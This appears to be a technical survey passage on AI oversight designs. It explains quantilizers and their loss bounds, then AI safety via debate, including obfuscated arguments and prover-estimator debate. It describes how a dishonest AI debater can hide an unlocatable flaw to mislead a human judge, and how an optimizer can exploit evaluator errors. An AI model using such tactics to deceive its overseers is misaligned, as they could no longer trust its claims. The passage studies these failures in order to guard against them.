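A designer can also accept the evaluator's errors and limit how hard any system searches for them. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced one such design, the quantilizer, by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as the actions careful people take. It ranks the actions by score and draws one at random from the top fraction q of the distribution.

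Let γ(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution. The quantilizer discards a share 1 − q of the probability and scales up the rest, so it takes action a with a probability of at most γ(a)/q. For any cost c(a) that is never negative,

expected cost ≤ Σ [γ(a)/q] × c(a) = (1/q) × expected cost under γ.

With q = 0.01, a quantilizer's expected loss is at most 100 times that of the trusted distribution. Suppose an action drawn from the trusted distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a loss of 10,000 and otherwise causes none. The expected loss is 0.01 under the trusted distribution and at most 1 under the quantilizer. If the evaluator overrates the harmful action enough to rank it first, an optimizer that always takes the highest-scoring action incurs a loss of 10,000.

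The derivation doesn't assume that the evaluator is accurate, so we can take the cost to be the evaluator's overstatement, the amount by which Ŝ(a) exceeds S(a). If this averages 0.002 over trusted actions, it averages at most 0.2 over the quantilizer's choices. A designer therefore needs only a small average error on trusted actions. Training and testing aim for something close to this, though testing can still miss rare, large errors.

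Quantilizing makes the system less useful. If the evaluator is perfect and the values of trusted actions are standard normal, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 averages 2.7, while the best of a million actions averages 4.9. The bound also applies to good actions. If one trusted action in a million solves a problem, the quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking it on each attempt, even if the evaluator ranks it first. It will therefore rarely solve problems that people almost never solve.

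Best-of-n sampling with n = 100 has the same bound as the quantilizer, because the chance that an action appears among 100 draws is at most 100 times its probability. It averages 2.5 on the same values, slightly less than the quantilizer. Huang and colleagues' sampler for reward models also limits how much more likely any one response can become.

The guarantee weakens if the system quantilizes each step of a plan separately. Ten steps with q = 0.01 can make a sequence of actions 100^10, or 10^20, times as likely as under the trusted distribution, so the limit should apply to whole plans. Risk also accumulates with repeated use. If a disaster has a one-in-a-million probability under that distribution, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may cause it once in 10,000 plans.

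The optimizer must also have no influence over the trusted distribution. If it generates the candidates, the top 1% may all be exploits. A trained model of human behaviour is a weaker basis than the behaviour itself, because the bound then limits only how far the optimizer departs from the model, not from what humans do, as with Cohen and colleagues' imitators.

### Debate about a posterior

A quantilizer gives up unusual plans, some of which may be very good. To accept such a plan safely, an evaluator needs a reason to trust it, but many good plans have no short proof. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to check more complicated claims. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge who could not have found the answer alone decides which system won.

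Debate can in principle check exact inference. For example, a dishonest debater might claim that the earlier formula, which has three variables and two satisfying assignments, has three satisfying assignments.

1. The judge asks for separate counts with x1 true and x1 false. The dishonest debater claims two and one. The correct counts are one and one, so the opponent challenges the count for x1 true.
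2. The dishonest debater divides these two into one with x2 true and one with x2 false. No satisfying assignment has both x1 and x2 true, so the opponent challenges that count.
3. The dishonest debater says that the remaining assignment has x3 true. The judge checks the assignment (true, true, true), finds that it breaks the last clause, and rejects the original claim.

If a total is wrong, at least one of its parts is wrong, so an opponent who knows the correct counts can always lead the judge to an error. For a formula with a hundred variables, the judge needs only a hundred additions and one check. A posterior probability in such a network is a ratio of two counts, so two debates can verify it.

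However, the debaters must know the counts, which are #P-hard to compute. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) notes that the 2018 proposal assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. If their computing power is limited, the dishonest debater may offer two counts where neither side can tell which is wrong.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

Barnes and Christiano reported this problem in *Debate update* (2020), after trying debate with human debaters and judges. They fixed several weaknesses in the rules but found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They had no remedy for these obfuscated arguments.

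For example, suppose a debater claims that a large number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into a thousand ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that the number is not prime, so the honest one knows that a claim about some range is false. But finding that range may require factoring the number, and challenging a range at random has about a one in a thousand chance of finding the error. The judge can't accept the honest debater's word that there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a correct argument.

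Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, prove that debate can work when the honest side can carry out the whole computation. Their protocols require the honest debater to do little more computing than solving the problem would take, and they need only a fixed number of human judgements, regardless of the computation's length. The researchers extend these results to human judgements that vary at random.

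For example, one debater writes out a million steps of a calculation. The other repeats the calculation and points to the first step that differs. Both agree on everything before it, so the judge has to check only that step.

This kind of debate requires a calculation that a debater can finish and write out. If an evaluator estimated a posterior with a million steps of MCMC, the debate could rule out lies about the computation and establish that the program returned 3%. It couldn't establish that the exact posterior is 3%, because nobody has carried out that calculation.

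*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that even a feasible computation may be too long when written in a form that people can judge. The debaters then have to break the problem into parts without writing everything out, which makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

### Estimates in place of a search for the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the honest opponent's task. The prover still breaks its claim into parts, but the opponent, now called the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. The prover can then dispute an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part.

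In the example, the estimator can give each of the thousand ranges a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. These estimates imply about one factor overall, which is consistent with a number that isn't prime. A prover who can't find the factor either can't show that any particular estimate is badly wrong. The estimates only need to be indistinguishable from correct ones with the prover's computing power. This is meant to prevent a failure described by AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which a dishonest debater uses an efficient strategy that forces an honest opponent to solve an intractable problem.

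The theorem assumes that arguments are stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't change the conclusion. Suppose an honest prover has a valid argument with a thousand necessary steps. If the estimator gives each step a probability of 99.9% and treats the steps as independent, the whole argument gets a probability of only 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The judge would then reject a true conclusion even though every estimate is nearly right. So the protocol can block obfuscated arguments but also reject some sound ones.

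Bayesian arguments can be unstable in the same way. Suppose a plan's merit depends on a thousand independent observations, each of which changes the odds by a factor that the debaters can estimate to within 1%. If all the errors point in one direction, the final odds are wrong by a factor of 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. A designer would need to stop such errors from accumulating, perhaps by grouping the observations into a few summaries that the judge can check directly.

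The guarantees also assume that training produces debaters who play well and that the judge answers the simple questions correctly. Theoretical work continued in 2026 with *Debate is efficient with your time*, whose title refers to the human effort of judging. For computations that include queries to an outside source such as a human judge, *How to Avoid Debate* replaces the two debaters with a single prover and keeps both the prover's and the judge's work small. It builds on interactive proofs, in which a verifier questions a prover and catches false claims with high probability. If the verifier only has to resist polynomial-time cheaters, older cryptographic protocols already allow very fast checks of any NP statement. An optimizer could use such a protocol to prove that it has a satisfying assignment, but it would have to find the assignment first.
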